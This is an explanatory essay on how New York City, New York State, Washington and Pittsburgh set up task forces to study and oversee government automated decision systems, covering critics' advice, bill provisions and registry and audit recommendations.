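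Washington set up another temporary body, its AI Task Force, in 2024. The task force studies AI throughout the state, including at private companies, and divided the work among eight subcommittees on fields such as education. Its *Interim Report* (December 2025) recommends that legislators regulate high-risk AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. Developers and users of these systems would have to adopt procedures for limiting harm and publish how they manage risk. This is a weaker check than Hasegawa's original bill, which would have required an agency to get an official's approval before using a system. The report also recommends evaluating high-risk uses to decide whether to prohibit some of them, a question the 2021 workgroup had likewise left to others.

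## What critics told other governments, and how Pittsburgh built its task force

The shadow report that Pincus found so valuable in Washington includes a chapter for governments planning their own task forces. In August 2018 a coalition of New York advocates had sent the city's task force a letter of recommendations, which they hoped would also "assist other advocates in their local efforts". The letter is on the website of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York. By December 2019, Richardson and her contributors were telling other governments how to avoid repeating what had happened in New York.

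### The shadow report's advice

Richardson's most important advice is that a task force must have authority to obtain information about every system a government uses, without special exemptions. Studying them all in depth might be too much work, so members should be able to choose examples that show the different ways these systems affect people. New York's members had no such authority. According to Richardson, many agencies resisted or gave "selective information about one system". This is harsher than the city's own account, which describes four examples. On either account, officials decided what the members saw. She also criticised Local Law 49's exemptions for policing and public safety, because they left agencies too free to judge what to withhold.

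She wanted a task force to include people from community organisations and direct service providers as members, not just consult them. New York's task force only consulted the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, whose landlord planned to install face recognition at the entrance. Two of them testified at a public forum in May 2019. A month later one of the co-chairs and Vincent Southerland, a task force member from New York University's law school, met the tenants' association. Local Law 49 did not cover private landlords' systems, so the tenants could not have expected much from the task force. But they might have to live with such a system, and their association later endorsed the shadow report.

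Local Law 49 set aside no money. Richardson advised governments to pay members who could not serve as part of their jobs, to cover costs such as childcare during evening meetings, and to hire independent experts. The payments would make it easier for poorer residents to serve, but none of these measures would have solved New York's main problem. The members already included experts, but they lacked permission to see the systems.

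Richardson thinks public education also needs a budget. Harvard graduate students built a website, automating.nyc, to explain the city's systems to residents because nobody else had, and the city took no part. At the first public forum, the organisers ended the comments early while residents were asking about public education.

Richardson also told task forces to review procurement and public records laws. New York requires agencies to study the market before most purchases above $100,000, but several automated systems cost less than that. The city's task force left procurement for others to examine. Richardson asked whether public records laws gave residents and criminal defendants the information they needed to challenge a system. Defendants in New York had good reason to want that information, because two weeks after Vacca introduced his bill in 2017, ProPublica and the New York Times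 reported that the medical examiner's office had used a faulty algorithm on DNA samples in thousands of cases.

The advice on procurement is important because a power to demand an agency's records covers only the records the agency has. Washington's corrections department, for example, had little access to the algorithm behind WA ONE.

Richardson warned that much of New York's experience would not be "directly transferable", because politics, history and economic conditions vary. She gave reasons for most of her recommendations so that other governments could adapt them. Her warning is fair, since advice about a mayor who controlled every appointment did not apply in Vermont, for instance, where the legislature had already divided the appointments to its task force among several offices.

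### A state bill built on the city's law

In June 2019, before the city's task force had reported, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed a corrected version of it. His bill, S. 6428, *An act creating the "automated decision systems task force"* (New York State Senate, 2019), would have set up a similar body to study state agencies. He introduced it two months after the task force's co-chairs told the City Council that they would not produce a list of systems.

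Five of the bill's recommendations repeat Local Law 49 almost word for word. For example, both call for a process that will "allow the public to meaningfully assess how such system functions", in the wording of the New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018). Both also dissolve the task force 60 days after it reports. But the bill's definition covers software that "aims to aid or replace human decision-making" instead of the city's "computerized implementations of algorithms".

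The other differences are mostly about power and access:

| | Local Law 49 | S. 6428 |
|---|---|---|
| List of systems in use | Not required | The task force must compile one |
| Members | Officials may serve | 15 people from outside government, at least seven from charities representing those affected |
| Appointments | The mayor or a designee | The governor, attorney general and legislative leaders |
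| Agencies' duty to supply data | None | On the chair's request |
| Exemptions from disclosure | Policing, public safety, proprietary information and other laws | None stated |
| Public hearings | Not required | Regular, with video and written records |

The copied text shows the city's influence on the bill, and most of these changes answer complaints that members and advocates had made about the city's task force. Gounardes did not mention those complaints in his published statement, but his supporters did. In a press release the day after he introduced the bill, S.T.O.P. (2019), the surveillance watchdog that Albert Fox Cahn founded, contrasted the bill's guarantee of access with city officials' refusal to share information. Richardson endorsed the bill in the same release.

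The bill would have paid members only their expenses, so it did not match all the advice that Richardson published six months later. The bill went to the Senate's technology committee in January 2020 and died there, according to LegiScan's *NY S06428* (2019). Gounardes later co-sponsored a measure by Senator Kristen Gonzalez that requires state agencies to publish impact assessments of their automated decision-making. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists an approval memo for it dated 19 December 2025.

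### What other critics concluded

Fast Company ran Cahn's article under a headline that called the first effort to regulate AI "a spectacular failure". That is a defensible verdict on the task force, but the task force never regulated anything. The Council had removed every rule for agencies from Vacca's bill before passing it. Cahn himself described this change as a "more politically viable compromise". New York's experience therefore shows how a study group without power can fail, but it is poor evidence about what binding rules would have done. Cahn still saw promise in study groups, and when he endorsed S. 6428, he predicted that it could create "a model for the rest of the country".

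In a 2022 article for The Markup, Feathers counted nearly 40 state bills to study or regulate agencies' use of ADS in the four years after New York created its task force. He attributed the bills to "a steady stream of reporting" about the harm that algorithms had done, rather than to New York's example. The article appeared in 2023 testimony to a committee of Maryland's legislature, so legislators there could have read about New York, though this doesn't show that the story changed anyone's vote.

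In his 2021 article *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms*, Noah Bunnell, then a law student at Columbia University, blamed the wording of Local Law 49 for much of what went wrong. He argued that the law defined automated decision systems too broadly, gave members no power to compel agencies to disclose information, and required the task force to disband soon after reporting. He also blamed the mayor's control of the task force, because the mayor's staff had little reason to impose new duties on the mayor's agencies.

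Bunnell proposed a permanent, independent commission in each city or state, with power to write rules, audit systems, subpoena records and take action against agencies. He pointed out that most states already have ethics commissions, many of which can investigate other parts of government. He thought a commission could revise its rules as technology changed, which legislatures are poorly suited to do. Independence would help it resist pressure from vendors and the agencies it oversaw.

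New York's case supports his diagnosis better than his remedy, an independent commission. The task force's record is good evidence that a powerless group will struggle to get information from the officials who run it. But New York had no independent commission to compare it with, and other cases complicate the argument for one. Washington's workgroup published a blunt assessment of a system used in the state's prisons, even though state officials filled most of its seats. New York City later got an annual list of its agencies' tools through an ordinary reporting law, without a commission.

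Bunnell also preferred two bills from other states to New York City's law. The Massachusetts bill would create a permanent commission to survey every state system. The other was Washington's HB 1655, though he doubted that Washington should hold every system to the same detailed rules. He hoped New York State would give its own task force stronger powers to investigate than the city's had. S. 6428 already did this in part by requiring agencies to supply data.

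He argued that New York is such a large and attractive customer that it can press vendors to be open about their products. If a smaller government made the same demands, vendors might refuse.

When the New York City Council passed the GUARD Act in November 2025, City & State counted it as at least the third attempt in six years to create a framework for regulating AI. This supports the conclusion that the task force, the city's first attempt, left the problem unsolved, which is a narrower claim than Cahn's or Bunnell's.

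### A task force outside government

No government created Pittsburgh's task force, so it did not depend on a mayor. The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms formed in 2020 at Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh institute for cyber law and policy, and published its report in 2022. Two foundations, the Heinz Endowments and the Hillman Foundation, supported the work. Most of the 21 members were academics, and others came from foundations, community organisations and civil rights groups. Seven officials from the city and surrounding Allegheny County sat on a separate advisory panel and did not sign the report.

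Under this arrangement, officials could advise the members but could not block a recommendation. However, it also meant that the members had no legal right to see an agency's records and that neither government had to act on their recommendations.

Pittsburgh's task force planned four initial community meetings to consult residents, but because of the pandemic it could hold only two, which drew 47 people, before moving online. Residents complained that governments kept them uninformed and used data to punish people instead of helping them. Some wanted an independent board of experts to review algorithms. Richardson had advised giving affected people seats on task forces, and Pittsburgh did this mainly by appointing leaders of organisations, such as a former president of the local Urban League.

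The members chose to study how agencies introduced their systems rather than audit any of them. They described two systems at length. The county's Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, by predicting whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The county had published outside reviews of the tool's ethics, introduction and effects. The city, by contrast, had put nothing on its websites about a police system for predicting crime, which it had since suspended. In June 2020 the members wrote to Mayor Bill Peduto that the system should stay suspended, and he confirmed that it would.

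Skipping audits was sensible because the task force could not demand records. But without them, its members could praise the county's openness without judging whether its tool was accurate or fair. The task force also had ties to the tool. One member, Alexandra Chouldechova, had helped study it, and the county's human services director sat on the advisory panel. Washington's workgroup had examined only one system, but it reached its own conclusions about how well the agency had tested that system.

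### Pittsburgh's recommendations

The members asked local governments to publish a registry of their systems. Each entry would explain in plain language what the system was for, what data it used, what process it replaced and what harm it might do. Some members were working on a prototype website, which Pitt Cyber planned to release in 2022.

Higher-risk systems would also need independent outside reviews, covering the same subjects as the reviews of the county's child welfare tool. Officials would check planned purchases for algorithms before contracts reached the city council. Contracts would have to limit the vendor's trade secrecy claims and let outsiders audit the system. These proposals address the procurement problems that Richardson had raised. The members also advised governments to avoid facial recognition for the foreseeable future and to evaluate all the recommendations after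 a year.

Local governments were already doing some of this. The county had commissioned its outside reviews before the task force existed. In September 2020, the city council passed a bill that modestly regulated facial recognition, after police used a state system called JNET to identify a person they charged in connection with that year's racial justice protests. The bill exempted JNET. Both measures came before the report, so neither is evidence that local governments followed its advice.

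### What Pittsburgh took from New York

Several people worked on both efforts. Richardson spoke at Pittsburgh's meetings, as did Meredith Whittaker, who had served on New York's task force. Southerland, another member of New York's task force, commented on a draft of the report. Two of Pittsburgh's members, Ángel Díaz and Nyssa Taylor, had contributed to the shadow report. A third, Pitt Cyber's policy director Christopher Deluzio, had endorsed it.

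Pittsburgh's definition also seems to contain a piece of Local Law 49. It covers systems that use computation "to aid or replace government decisions, judgments, and/or policy implementations" affecting people's opportunities, rights or safety. The members credited most of the definition to a 2021 article by Richardson, but they added a phrase that her version lacks, "those derived from machine learning or other data-processing or artificial intelligence" techniques. The same phrase appears in Local Law 49, where "those" refers to "implementations". In Pittsburgh's definition, "those" has no plural noun to refer to, which suggests that somebody pasted the phrase in. The members may have found it in another text that had copied New York's law, but that law is the most likely origin.

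Even so, the members wrote that there was "no direct model for this work". They meant that no government had an oversight system they could simply adapt, and New York did not have one at the time. But they listed New York's report among the efforts others could learn from, and they cited it for one idea, offering printed copies of the registry's information in public libraries. They paid much more attention to Allegheny County's human services department, whose reviews they wanted other agencies to imitate.

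It is unclear whether New York's troubles led Pittsburgh to keep officials off its task force. Deluzio knew about those troubles before the group formed, because he had endorsed the shadow report in December 2019. But the members did not cite New York as a reason for their design, and Whittaker and Richardson addressed the task force only after it had formed. A university institute that convenes its own study group would probably choose its own members anyway.
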